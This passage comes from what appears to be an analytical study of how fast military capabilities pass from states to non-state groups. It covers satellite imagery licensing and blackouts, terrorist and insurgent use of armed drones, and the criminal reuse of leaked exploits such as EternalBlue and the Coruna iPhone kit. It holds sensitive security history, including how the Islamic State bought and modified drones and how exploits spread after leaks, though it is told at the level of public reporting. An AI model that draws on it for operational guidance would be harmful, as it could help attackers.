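The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, passed in 1996, set a separate rule for Israel. It forbids licensed American companies from selling images of the country more detailed than those "available from commercial sources", which the Commerce Department reads as foreign sources. The limit can therefore loosen only after foreign companies sell more detailed images, and it loosened slowly. Brothers (2020), in *Kyl-Bingaman Update*, told an advisory committee that the limit stayed at 2 m from 1998 to 2020, although by then 12 companies in 8 foreign countries were operating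 satellites that took sharper images and selling those images.

Brothers's office tested the market by trying to buy images from 16 foreign operators and resellers. Five sold images of Israel sharper than 2 m, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. The office obtained 12 sample images and had the resolution of each measured twice. The best was 0.4 m, about as sharp as its seller had advertised. American resellers need no licence, so they could already sell foreign images of Israel that were sharper than American satellite operators were allowed to sell. In July 2020 the Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) lowered the limit from 2 m to 0.4 m, which allows 25 times as many pixels for the same building. An Israeli defence official warned that militants could use the new images to pinpoint military and civilian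 sites, according to Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020). The warning was reasonable, but militants with money could have bought equally detailed images from a foreign seller before the limit changed.

The 2020 licensing rule extended this reasoning to the whole industry. NOAA had first proposed to sort satellites by how much they endangered national security. After companies objected, it sorted them by whether anyone else already sold similar data:

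| Tier | Who else offers similar data | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sellers outside US control | Only what statute requires, and no shutter control |
| 2 | Other US companies only | Shutter control |
| 3 | Nobody | Shutter control, plus special conditions, normally for one to three years |

NOAA justified the change by arguing that an American restriction protects nothing once a foreign company sells the same picture. It cited radar satellites, which see through cloud and darkness, where American licences stopped at a resolution of 0.5 m while foreign competitors sold 0.24 m. If the agency loosened each limit only after a foreign company had passed it, American companies could at best match their foreign competitors. NOAA also conceded that strict rules had arguably driven some operators to set up abroad, in which case the controls had helped create the competition that made them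 ineffective. More than 250 foreign systems had come into operation or reached the planning stage since 2006, when there were roughly 29.

The administration behind the rule openly wanted to attract satellite companies, and most of the pressure to loosen it came from commenters. The argument is still sound for image detail, which a buyer can get from one good foreign satellite, but it is weaker for how often a place is photographed, since very few companies anywhere can photograph the same spot every day.

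### Militants and mercenaries

Google released Google Earth, a free program for browsing satellite and aerial photographs, in June 2005. In January 2007 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that British troops raiding insurgents' homes in Basra, in southern Iraq, had found Google Earth printouts showing tents and other soft targets inside British bases. That October a commander of the al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades in Gaza told the *Guardian* that his group used Google Earth to help choose targets for its rockets. After ten gunmen from the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba attacked Mumbai in November 2008, killing 166 people, Indian investigators said the attackers had studied their targets on Google Earth.

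If the Basra printouts count as the first hostile use, it came a little over 40 years after governments could first take such pictures, but only 19 months after the pictures became free. Encryption took far longer to go from free software to routine use by terrorists, probably because it was less convenient to use than Google Earth.

The case that the images had real military value is strongest for Basra, where mortar crews could use them to aim at a tent they had no other safe way to locate. The rockets from Gaza were too inaccurate for a sharper map to make much difference. For the Mumbai attack, Lashkar-e-Taiba had also sent a scout, David Headley, to film the targets on repeated visits, and he could record entrances and corridors that satellite images don't show. All three groups used pictures that could be months or years old.

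The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had the money to buy recent satellite images. AFP's *Chinese firm sold satellites for intelligence to Russia's Wagner* (2023) reports that on 15 November 2022 a company in the business empire of Wagner's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, signed a contract with a Chinese firm, Beijing Yunze. For more than $30 million, the company bought two high-resolution satellites that the Chinese operator Chang Guang already had in orbit, along with additional services. Wagner could also request images from the rest of Chang Guang's fleet, then about 100 satellites, which can pass over the same place several times a day.

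A European security source told AFP that Wagner used the images in Ukraine and Africa, and that in May 2023, weeks before its mutiny, it ordered images of the road to Moscow. AFP saw the contract but could not confirm the order for images of Russia. SpaceNews reported that in January 2023 the United States sanctioned Spacety, another Chinese company, for allegedly supplying Wagner with radar images of Ukraine through a Russian technology firm.

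This is the one known case in which a non-state group bought the satellites themselves, but Wagner is not typical of armed groups because it was fighting the Russian state's war. An aerospace researcher told AFP that Russia could not have built such satellites itself, so a foreign company may have served the mercenaries better than their own government could. Owning the satellites probably gave Wagner less independence than one might expect, because it still needed people to steer them and ground stations to receive their pictures, and the contract bought services as well as hardware.

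The allegation about the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, is less well supported. Malay Mail's *Washington slams China-based satellite firm for ‘unacceptable’ support to Iran-backed Houthis* (2025) reported that on 17 April 2025 the US State Department accused Chang Guang of directly supporting Houthi attacks on American interests. The *Financial Times* had cited American officials saying that the company supplied images for targeting warships and merchant vessels in the Red Sea. The department's spokesperson gave little detail, according to Fortune. A year later the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) repeated the accusation, saying that Chang Guang had given the Houthis imagery to target American military assets, again without publishing evidence.

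The claim is plausible, but imagery alone would not have been enough. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers more than 80 km in three hours, so even an image delivered that quickly shows only where the ship used to be. The Houthis would still have needed another source, such as a drone, a radar or an observer on a boat, to find it again. Fresh satellite images are much more useful against fixed targets such as ports or air bases.

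The date of routine use therefore depends on the type of image. Militants in several countries were using free, older images by the late 2000s. Routine use of recent, high-resolution images may not have begun yet. The only cases are Wagner, a company with state backing, and the Houthis, whose use is alleged by a government at war with them.

### Cutting off the customer

Buyers of satellite images keep the pictures already delivered, but the company controls access to new ones. It can turn away a customer, black out a region, delay delivery or remove pictures from its archive. After the Basra raids, Google replaced its images of the city with older ones. In 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images that Washington had paid for. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can similarly close an account, whereas the author of an encryption program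 can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

The largest test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On 6 March Planet Labs began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. Before then, customers could usually see high-resolution images within a few hours of capture, according to Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). Within a week the company had extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. One researcher found that images of the Iranian coast available the day before had disappeared, according to Hvylya's *Planet Labs extends satellite blackout over Middle East*, which drew on *The Economist*.

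On 4 April, Planet Labs began indefinitely withholding images of the region taken since 9 March, with exceptions made case by case. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reported that the company did so at the request of the US government, which Planet said had asked every provider to do the same. Planet's competitor Vantor said it had not been asked and was applying its own long-standing limits on who could order or buy images of places where American and allied forces were operating.

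The government did not invoke shutter control, and under the 2020 rule it could not have done so for any Tier 1 satellite. But NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), summarizing *New York Times* reporting, notes that the government is also the industry's main customer. Companies therefore have good reason to treat its requests almost as orders.

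The blackout probably deprived Iran of little. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company, and Iran had its own satellite images. It published more than a hundred of them to show damage to bases used by American forces. In May the State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms. It accused one of supplying images to Iran, MizarVision of publishing images that revealed American military activity, and Chang Guang of photographing American bases at Iran's request. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* adds that MizarVision had worked partly from images sold by Western satellite operators. If so, resale may have been a way around the companies' controls.

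Journalists and researchers lost more, because none of their alternatives provided a new picture every day. Some bought individual pictures from Airbus, the European manufacturer, for a few hundred dollars each, and others used the European Union's free but much coarser Copernicus images. The *Washington Post* checked Iran's photographs against Copernicus and older Planet images and counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Sam Lair, a nonproliferation researcher, told Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay would have solved the targeting problem and that embarrassment probably drove the indefinite hold. He is right about aircraft and launchers, which move, but a two-week-old picture can still help an attacker target a fuel depot. Fresh pictures would also show an attacker which of its missiles had missed.

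The United States also influenced some foreign sellers. Kelevitch (2026) reports in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that by July the EU's export-control system had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after the United States formally protested. The United Arab Emirates owns five radar satellites with 25 cm resolution, but it built them with a Finnish company and so still depends to some degree on Finland's export policy.

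*Breaking Orbital Silence* (SatNews, 2026) reported on 5 July that Planet had restored its Middle East images. In November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) described restrictions on images of wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. It is unclear whether Planet had reimposed its limits or had only partly lifted them. The House Intelligence Committee has since asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry more tightly, which would reverse the loosening of regulation in 2020. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, objected that China could easily supply pictures of the same places, NEWSru.co.il reports.

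The record with Chinese sellers supports him. Washington sanctioned Chang Guang in December 2023. It then repeatedly asked Beijing to stop the company's alleged help to the Houthis, and Beijing refused, according to The Washington Times (2025). According to the State Department, the company was taking pictures for Iran the following year. Sellers can also cut off only the customers they recognise, and the Prigozhin company that signed for Wagner's two satellites was registered as a food trader.

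## Case history: armed drones

Some non-state groups received armed drones from allied governments, and others bought small drones from ordinary retailers and modified them. Large satellite-linked drones such as the Predator have hardly spread by either route. These three types of drone are different capabilities, each with its own lag between state and non-state use.

| Capability | First state use | First non-state use | Lag |
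|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range armed drone flown by satellite | October 2001 (Predator) | None known without a state's help | More than 25 years, unfinished |
| One-way attack drone | 1994 or earlier (Israel's Harpy) | 2006 (Hezbollah, a reported attempt) | 12 years or more |
| Small drone that carries or drops a bomb | 2012 (American Switchblade) | August to October 2016 (Hezbollah, Islamic State) | About 4 years |

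The first lag depends on what counts as having the capability. In Libya from 2016, and later in Sudan, foreign governments reportedly supplied or flew long-endurance armed drones for one side in a civil war. If this support counts, the lag is about 15 years.

A one-way attack drone flies into its target and explodes. The Harpy, which homes in on radar transmitters, was on sale by 1994, when China bought it. Starting instead with Germany's V-1 flying bomb of 1944 would give a lag of 62 years, but the V-1 was too inaccurate to hit a target much smaller than a city. For the third capability, the Switchblade, an armed drone small enough for a soldier's backpack, is a better starting point than the Predator. American troops had Switchblades in Afghanistan in 2012.

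### Drones supplied by Iran

Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese movement, learned about drones when Israel used them against it. In 1997 its fighters ambushed a team of Israeli commandos at Ansariya, in southern Lebanon. *Remotely Piloted Innovation* (Rassler, 2016) reports that Hezbollah had spent months watching poorly encrypted video from Israeli drones.

Hezbollah first flew a drone into Israel in 2004. The aircraft was probably an Iranian model, and Iranian officials have acknowledged sharing drone technology with the group. During the 2006 war Hezbollah sent at least three drones across the border, one of them reportedly carrying about 30 kg of explosives. Israel shot them all down, so having the aircraft was not enough to get past Israeli air defences.

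By 2018 the Houthis in Yemen had a drone called the Samad-3, whose range a UN panel put at 1,500 km, and they claimed to have attacked Dubai's airport with one. In February 2024 the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the ranges of the Houthis' main Iranian-supplied drones at 900 to 2,500 km. That July a Houthi drone killed a man in Tel Aviv.

Iran gave the Houthis drone designs, technical help and training, and the Houthis bought some of the parts on the world market. Other groups could buy parts too, so Iranian help is the most likely reason the Houthis' drones fly so much farther than almost any other group's. A group that relies on a government's help gets the capability when that government decides to share it, so the lag is hard to predict from the technology.

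### A cheaper product for a different customer

In 2010 the French company Parrot began selling the AR.Drone for $299. It was a *quadcopter*, a small aircraft with four rotors, and its owner steered it with a phone. The Chinese company DJI released its first Phantom in January 2013 for $679. By 2016 a buyer could get a Phantom 4 for about $1,400 and control it from more than three miles away.

Each Predator cost $5 million, including a share of the ground station, or about 3,500 times as much as a Phantom 4. The Predator's price never fell to a level that insurgents could pay, and its successor, the Reaper, cost more. The Islamic State got its bombers because photographers and hobbyists had created a market for a far less capable aircraft that turned out to be good enough. Anyone tracking the Predator's price in 2010 would have missed this route to armed drones.

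### The Islamic State's purchasing and paperwork

Hezbollah reportedly dropped two small bombs from a modified commercial drone over rebel positions in Syria in August 2016. The Islamic State used a booby-trapped drone that October, and in January 2017 it released a video of nearly a dozen bomb drops. In Mosul, Iraqi forces found drone mission reports that Islamic State fighters had filled in during 2015. The four-page form had checklists for before and after each flight, space for comments and boxes for the type of mission, including "bombing". The group had therefore been preparing for at least a year before an attack that seemed sudden.

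Two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Haque Sujan and Ataul Haque Sobuj, ran the best-documented purchasing network, using companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain as cover. On 24 March 2015 Sujan bought the same $1,376 batch of drone parts from one retailer twelve times, sometimes under different names. The parts were to go to Sanliurfa, a Turkish town an hour's drive from a border crossing that the Islamic State held. Rassler writes that the purchases from this period appear to have been legal.

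These early orders are better evidence of how easily the group could buy parts than of how it armed its quadcopters. Rassler, who corresponded with an FBI agent about the orders, concludes that the Islamic State probably wanted the parts for a project to counter American drones. After a drone strike killed Sujan in December 2015, the network seems to have switched to buying complete commercial drones.

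Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, linked nine drones found in the field to seven retailers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. One buyer ordered a drone through an Indian website in August 2016, someone activated it that November, apparently in Britain, and it was found soon afterwards in Tal Afar, in northern Iraq. None of the seven retailers had sold to the brothers. Nine drones are a small sample, but the lack of overlap suggests that the group had several supply networks, or changed its suppliers, and that closing one shop would have achieved little.

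The group also needed somewhere to modify what it bought, and holding Mosul and other cities gave it factories, machine tools and captured explosives. A central committee already oversaw rocket and mortar production, with written standards and inspectors, and the drone papers show the same practices. The group spent only thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment.

The drones disrupted the Iraqi advance out of proportion to the number of people they killed. General Raymond Thomas, who led U.S. Special Operations Command, recalled a 24-hour period in early 2017 when 70 drones flew and the advance nearly stopped. At one point 12 were overhead, and the only defence was small-arms fire. Military officials believed the bombing had killed a little over a dozen people in all, although a surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital was receiving at least ten wounded a day. The Pentagon started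 a $700 million programme to find countermeasures. Iraqi state forces copied the idea from the terrorist group and began dropping bombs from quadcopters themselves.

### Why the bombing stopped

In June 2017, the Islamic State's drones were still bombing fighters near Raqqa, its Syrian capital, many times a day. There were only seven reported sightings in all of September. Quadcopters had not become scarcer or more expensive, so something else must have caused the decline.

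That summer, American aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders whom U.S. officials held responsible for obtaining, arming or distributing the drones. Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July. DJI had programmed its drones not to fly over large parts of Iraq and Syria, but the group built some of its own aircraft, and a skilled user could probably have bypassed the restriction. Police in Spain, Bangladesh and Denmark arrested Sobuj and others in late September, too late to account for most of the drop.

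Losing territory was probably the main cause. A man with one quadcopter can hide in a flat, but a programme that flies dozens a day needs workshops, training sites and record-keepers, which are easier for an enemy to find. Other groups found it much easier to buy drones, as the Islamic State had, than to run a drone programme on the same scale.

### Why export rules missed the small drones

The main international agreement on missile exports is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six allies set up in 1987. It is an understanding among governments, not a treaty. Its strictest category covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members are supposed to refuse almost all such sales. Aircraft with the same range but a smaller payload fall into a looser category.

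The thresholds reflect the original worry that a government would deliver a nuclear warhead. The Predator's range is well above the limit, but its payload of about 200 kg puts it in the looser category. The larger Reaper falls in the strict one. A Phantom 4 can fly about 5 km from its pilot, a sixtieth of the range at which the rules begin to apply to complete drones.

Lowering the thresholds would have required governments to license motors, cameras and batteries that also go into toys and other consumer goods. Checking destinations would have been more practical. Turkish authorities detained one of Sujan's shipments to Sanliurfa, a batch of rocket electronics, and sent it back to the seller. A retailer that received twelve identical orders in one day for a town near the Syrian war could also have asked questions. Such checks would have raised the group's costs, though probably not by much,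 because it could buy from so many countries.

Iranian supply was a different problem, because existing rules covered the weapons and Iran did not obey them. Iran does not belong to the regime, but a UN arms embargo on the Houthis had been in force since April 2015. In January 2018 a UN panel found that Iran had broken the embargo by failing to prevent the supply of missiles and drones.

Export controls may have helped keep large armed drones away from non-state groups, although the need for runways, trained crews and satellite time would have stopped most groups anyway. The controls also had a drawback similar to the one in satellite imagery. China, which is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, sold armed drones to governments that the United States had turned down, and in July 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the regime's rules so that it could export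 more.

### From improvised drops to 25 drones in the Sahel

*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) traces armed groups' use of drones in West Africa from the first documented strike, in September 2023, when JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, dropped improvised bombs on a militia camp in central Mali. Tuareg rebels, who now call themselves the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), followed in July 2024.

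Within a year both groups had moved on to *first-person-view* (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. JNIM was flying them by February 2025. In June 2025 the FLA used one with an anti-tank warhead against a convoy of Russia's Africa Corps. On 11 March 2026, two and a half years after JNIM's first drop, the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. Lyammouri and Milnes find that one group now sometimes gains a capability within two months of another.

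The Gao attack was less impressive than the number of drones suggests. People flew the drones, so it was not a swarm in the strict sense of aircraft that coordinate among themselves, though some reports called it one. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of them, and satellite pictures from the next day show no major damage.

Using Ukrainian training data, Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the attack required 18 pilots, 8,600 hours of training, about 180 practice drones and a wider team of about 54 people. They infer that preparation may have begun as early as July 2024. The training hours amount to only about twelve full-time weeks per pilot, so the estimate of 20 months depends on the group having trained slowly, perhaps because it lacked instructors and spare drones. The estimate comes from a model rather than from records of what the FLA did.

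Not every group keeps advancing. JNIM carries out the most drone strikes in the Sahel but has shown nothing new for over a year. It mostly drops bombs, probably because it can then reuse the drones. Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones, more than a lack of skill, keeps these groups from carrying out more damaging attacks. Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, and no Sahelian group has the factories or the state sponsor to come close to that.

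### Skills from the war in Ukraine

Fibre-optic drones show how quickly a wartime invention can now spread. A thin cable links the aircraft to its pilot, so the enemy has no radio signal to jam. Russian forces were using these drones by 2024. Lyammouri and Milnes say the FLA had them from July 2025, but some of their evidence is indirect. For example, jamming had no apparent effect during an attack near Aguelhok in April 2026, though it could have failed for another reason.

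The evidence is firmer for Hezbollah, which released its first video of a fibre-optic drone attack on an Israeli tank in late March 2026. *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (Stracquadanio, 2026) reports that the group seems to make the drones locally from civilian electronics. The lag from Russian to non-state use was therefore about two years, or perhaps one if the FLA came first. Either is shorter than any of the three lags in the table.

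How Hezbollah learned is uncertain. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian drones, told Stracquadanio that the group was teaching itself, but also thought Russia had probably trained Iran, which could then have passed on the skills. Both explanations could be true, because anyone can study combat footage online and practise on a simulator. No public evidence shows that Russian instructors were necessary.

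In Syria the transfer was more direct. According to reports in late 2024, Ukrainian intelligence had sent about 150 FPV drones and some 20 experienced operators to Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew Bashar al-Assad that December. The group already had its own drone unit and workshops, so its drone capability predated Ukraine's help. Mali's government cut diplomatic relations with Ukraine in August 2024 after a Ukrainian intelligence spokesman hinted that Ukraine had helped Tuareg rebels there. Ukraine denied supporting them. In both countries the group was fighting an ally of Russia, which gave Ukraine a motive to help.

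Some claims about Mexican cartels are rumour, but their use of armed drones is well established and predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In October 2017, Mexican police arrested four men in Guanajuato with a rifle and a commercial drone rigged to drop an explosive. GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026) dates the cartels' first use of drones for smuggling to the early 2010s and describes armed drones as routine today, with rival gangs, police and civilians among the targets. The full-scale war in Ukraine may have improved the cartels' methods, but it cannot explain why they started using armed drones.

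The best evidence that veterans of the war in Ukraine have brought drone skills to criminal groups comes from a *Washington Post* investigation. According to a summary in unomasuno, *Cárteles mexicanos entrenan drones con veteranos colombianos de la guerra en Ucrania*, a U.S. official and other people with direct knowledge said that criminal groups pay or coerce Colombian veterans to fly drones for them. This is plausible because a returning pilot has tacit knowledge that a video cannot supply.

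The evidence that cartels send their own members to Ukraine for training is weaker. *Fiber-optic drones and cartel members at the front* (Rodríguez, 2026) describes a 25-second video in which a fighter, apparently on the Ukrainian side, says he belongs to the Jalisco cartel. Journalists questioned whether the video was authentic, and Mexico's president promised an inquiry. Two days later, Tribuna's *Rusia acusa a Ucrania de entrenar a presuntos sicarios de cárteles mexicanos* (2026) reported that Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed at least 80 suspected cartel members had trained in Ukraine's army. Russia has an obvious interest in making that accusation. A few cartel members may well have fought in Ukraine, but the figure of 80 deserves little weight without other evidence.

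### Whether cheap drones do the same job

A sceptic could still say that the state's lead has hardly shrunk. A Predator could circle for up to a day while its crew sat on another continent, and intelligence agencies told the crew whom to look for. This let the United States hunt individuals in countries where it had few or no troops. In 2016 Rassler judged that terrorists' drones had not yet changed the course of any conflict, and that a terrorist attack with a single drone was unlikely to have a strategic effect because commercial models had too little range, endurance and payload. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli have built a broader theory on how hard it is to supply the support that such aircraft need.

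Later events have weakened the second half of Rassler's judgement. A military expert close to Hezbollah estimates that the group's fibre-optic drones cost $300 to $400 each. Crissy (2026) reports in *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* that they became its main weapon against Israeli forces in southern Lebanon after a ceasefire in April. Hezbollah claimed more than 70 explosive-drone attacks between March and mid-August. In October 2023 Hamas used small drones to knock out cameras and observation towers along the Gaza border before its fighters crossed. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham used a small drone to kill a senior Syrian security commander in Hama, the kind of targeted killing that made the Predator famous.

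These attacks took place near a front line or a border, within range of a pilot on the ground. The drones can do some of what artillery and anti-tank missiles do, at a fraction of the price. The Houthis can strike much farther away, but at that distance a one-way drone is useful mainly against stationary targets. Armed groups can now strike precisely at short range and, with Iran's help, reach targets at long range, but they still cannot watch a distant road for a day and then strike one car on it.

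Cheap drones can, however, make a state's expensive ones harder to use. In September and October 2025 the FLA attacked sites in northern Mali that the army used to control its Bayraktar TB2s, large armed drones made in Turkey. Pro-government sources disputed the damage from the first strike. In April 2026 the rebels briefly captured an intact Bayraktar control station at Kidal, the site of the October strike. To use a Bayraktar themselves, they would also have needed the aircraft, its missiles and a trained crew.

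## Case history: cyber exploits

Unlike the rebels who captured a Bayraktar control station, someone who steals a hacking tool gets a complete copy that works immediately and can be copied again for free, though it may not work for long.

An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw in software to make a system do something its owner does not want. A *zero-day* exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so the maker has had zero days to fix it. The maker fixes a flaw by releasing a *patch*, an update that protects only the people who install it.

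A group may have an exploit copied from someone else, people who can find new flaws and write exploits for them, or the organisation to run an operation, which means choosing targets, staying hidden and using what it steals. It can have any one of these without the others.

People outside government have always been able to find software flaws. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that spread through such flaws and disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The state-only capabilities were particular secret exploits and the long operations governments built around them.

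### EternalBlue

The NSA's EternalBlue exploit has the best-documented dates. It used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. Panda Security's *Not Just WannaCry* (2017) traces the flaw to the release of Windows XP in October 2001. According to the *New York Times*, NSA analysts spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the code to exploit it. The *Washington Post* reported that the agency then used EternalBlue for more than five years, and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool.

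Microsoft patched the flaw used by EternalBlue, an NSA exploit, on 14 March 2017 (*MS17-010*, 2017). A month later the Shadow Brokers, a group whose members are not publicly known, posted the exploit online with other NSA tools. They had been leaking the agency's files since August 2016, and *EternalBlue* (2018), a technical history of the exploit, counts this as their fifth public leak.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the leak |
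|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 31 days before |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 0 |
| 21 April | First large wave of attacks | 7 |
| 24 April | First well-supported criminal use | 10 |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 28 |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 74 |

WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers, disrupted British hospitals and demanded a ransom. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes it to a North Korean state hacking team, although it looked like the work of ordinary criminals. The United States and its allies attribute NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies around the world, to Russian military intelligence. In each of these attacks, the two most famous uses of the leaked exploit, a government was therefore probably reusing another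 government's tool, so neither shows when non-state groups began using it.

Criminals had started earlier and more quietly. Panda Security found that at least one criminal group had been using EternalBlue since 24 April to install software that mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers. *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* describes how Proofpoint discovered a mining campaign by accident. Its researchers had put a vulnerable computer online to catch WannaCry, but a miner called Adylkuzz infected it within 20 minutes. They repeated the test several times with the same result.

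Proofpoint is confident only that Adylkuzz was using the exploit by 2 May. Payments to one of the miners' accounts rose from 24 April, but the company could not confirm that its Adylkuzz sample from that day spread through EternalBlue. Both firms saw miners that closed the flaw after getting in, to keep rivals out, so they may have been watching the same people. SecurityWeek reported a claim by another firm, Secdo, that attacks had begun in mid-April, but the evidence for 24 April is stronger.

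The diffusion lag from the NSA's first use to the first criminal use was therefore more than five years, and only the last ten days of it came after the leak. Secrecy was the obstacle for most of that time. Once leaked, the exploit was free. The miners already had a way to make money from other people's computers, since older versions of Adylkuzz date from October 2014, and the NSA's tool gave them access to more machines. The three accounts that Proofpoint described had received about $43,000 in total.

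Another tool from the leak, DoublePulsar, was a *backdoor*, a hidden program that lets an attacker return to a computer and install more software. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that it was on more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before WannaCry. SC Magazine reported that on 21 April one firm found 56,586 infected machines, up from 30,626 three days earlier, while another firm found 106,410. The scans could not identify who had installed the backdoor, and Check Point Research did not know whether one attacker or many were responsible.

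A foreign group had similar tools before the leak. Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye, a hacking group that American officials link to China's government, was using a version of DoublePulsar by March 2016. Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tools after observing an NSA attack, which would mean that using an exploit can be enough to let others copy it.

Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to a theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. The comparison understates how easily exploits spread, because an exploit, unlike a missile, can be copied and reused. But it also leaves out that Microsoft could block the stolen exploit on any computer whose owner installed the patch, whereas a manufacturer can't disarm a stolen missile.

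### Stuxnet and Hacking Team

Criminals had copied a state's exploit in much the same way seven years earlier. Stuxnet, which damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, was widely reported to have been built jointly by the United States and Israel. It spread partly through a flaw in how Windows handles shortcut icons. According to *Stuxnet Before the .lnk File Vulnerability*, its makers added the exploit for this flaw around March 2010.

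A Belarusian antivirus company found the program on 17 June, and Krebs on Security (2010) described the flaw publicly on 15 July. Virus Bulletin's *Chim Chymine* (2010) reports that developers of unrelated programs were experimenting with the flaw by 20 July. On 22 July, ESET (2010) reported a new family of malicious software that used it to install a program for recording keystrokes. By 26 July, *LNK Vulnerability* (Sean, 2010), a post on the security firm F-Secure's blog, listed four families whose developers had copied the attack, including Zeus, which criminals used to steal bank passwords.

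Microsoft released its patch on 2 August, so the copycats had almost two weeks without one. They copied only the method of getting in. Antivirus programs could recognise that method in all of the new families, because they used the flaw in the same way even though they installed different things.

The lag is about four months if counted from Stuxnet's use of the exploit. But in 2015 the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky reported that an older spying program, Fanny, had used the same flaw in 2008, which makes the lag two years. Kaspersky attributed Fanny to a group that most analysts identify with the NSA. So for years the known start date was too late, as it was for public-key cryptography.

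On 5 July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of emails, invoices and source code from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. The files included a working exploit for Adobe Flash, a program that then played much of the video on the web. By 7 July criminals had added the exploit to the kits they used to infect website visitors' computers. Adobe patched the flaw the next day.

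### The iPhone kits of 2026

Coruna, a set of 23 exploits for iPhones, reached criminals without a public leak. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three users. In February 2025 a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using parts of it against carefully chosen targets. That summer, in July according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on Ukrainian websites, where it attacked selected visitors from one area. By the end of the year a criminal group operating from China had placed it on many fake financial websites. There the kit infected vulnerable iPhones in any location and looked for the contents of 18 cryptocurrency apps.

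About ten months passed between the first use Google saw and the first criminal use. The true lag is probably longer, because some of the exploits were written for iPhone software from 2019. Google does not know how the exploit kit changed hands but suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

The Coruna iPhone hacking kit may be American. Its notes are in fluent English, and a researcher named Cole told WIRED that parts of the code resembled tools publicly attributed to the US government. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Cole's view and a TechCrunch report in which two anonymous former employees of the defence contractor L3Harris said that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of Coruna. Two of the exploits use flaws from a spying campaign that Kaspersky exposed in 2023, but this is weaker evidence because other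 people could have written exploits for those flaws once they were public.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) found that several surveillance companies and suspected state groups had used the second kit, DarkSword, from November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. It named no criminal group. Within a week of that report, someone had posted a version publicly on GitHub, according to Android Authority's *A severe iPhone exploit is now public, and anyone can use it* (2026). DarkSword therefore went from its first known use to open availability in under five months.

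The leaked version needed much less preparation than the earlier attacks. TechRepublic's *New ‘DarkSword’ Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack* quotes Matthias Frielingsdorf, a co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, who thought the files were far too easy to reuse and doubted that anyone could contain them. Other experts told CyberScoop that the iPhone's defences were still excellent. Both views are reasonable, because Apple had fixed all six flaws by the time Google published, and the danger was to people who had not updated their phones.

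| Exploit | First known state or spyware-customer use | Criminal use | Lag from that use | Lag from publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows shortcut flaw | 2008, or March 2010 in Stuxnet | 20–22 July 2010 | 2 years, or 4 months | 5–7 days |
| Hacking Team's Flash exploit | Unknown | 7 July 2015 | Unknown | 2 days |
| EternalBlue | 2012 or earlier | 24 April 2017 | More than 5 years | 10 days |
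| Coruna | February 2025 or earlier | End of 2025 | 10 months or more | Not published first |

In every case where the exploit was published, the lag from publication is days, while the lag from first use ranges from months to years. Secrecy can evidently last a long time, but once it ends, almost nothing else slows criminals down. These are famous cases, though, so exploits that leaked but were never used would not be among them.

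### Why a leaked exploit decays

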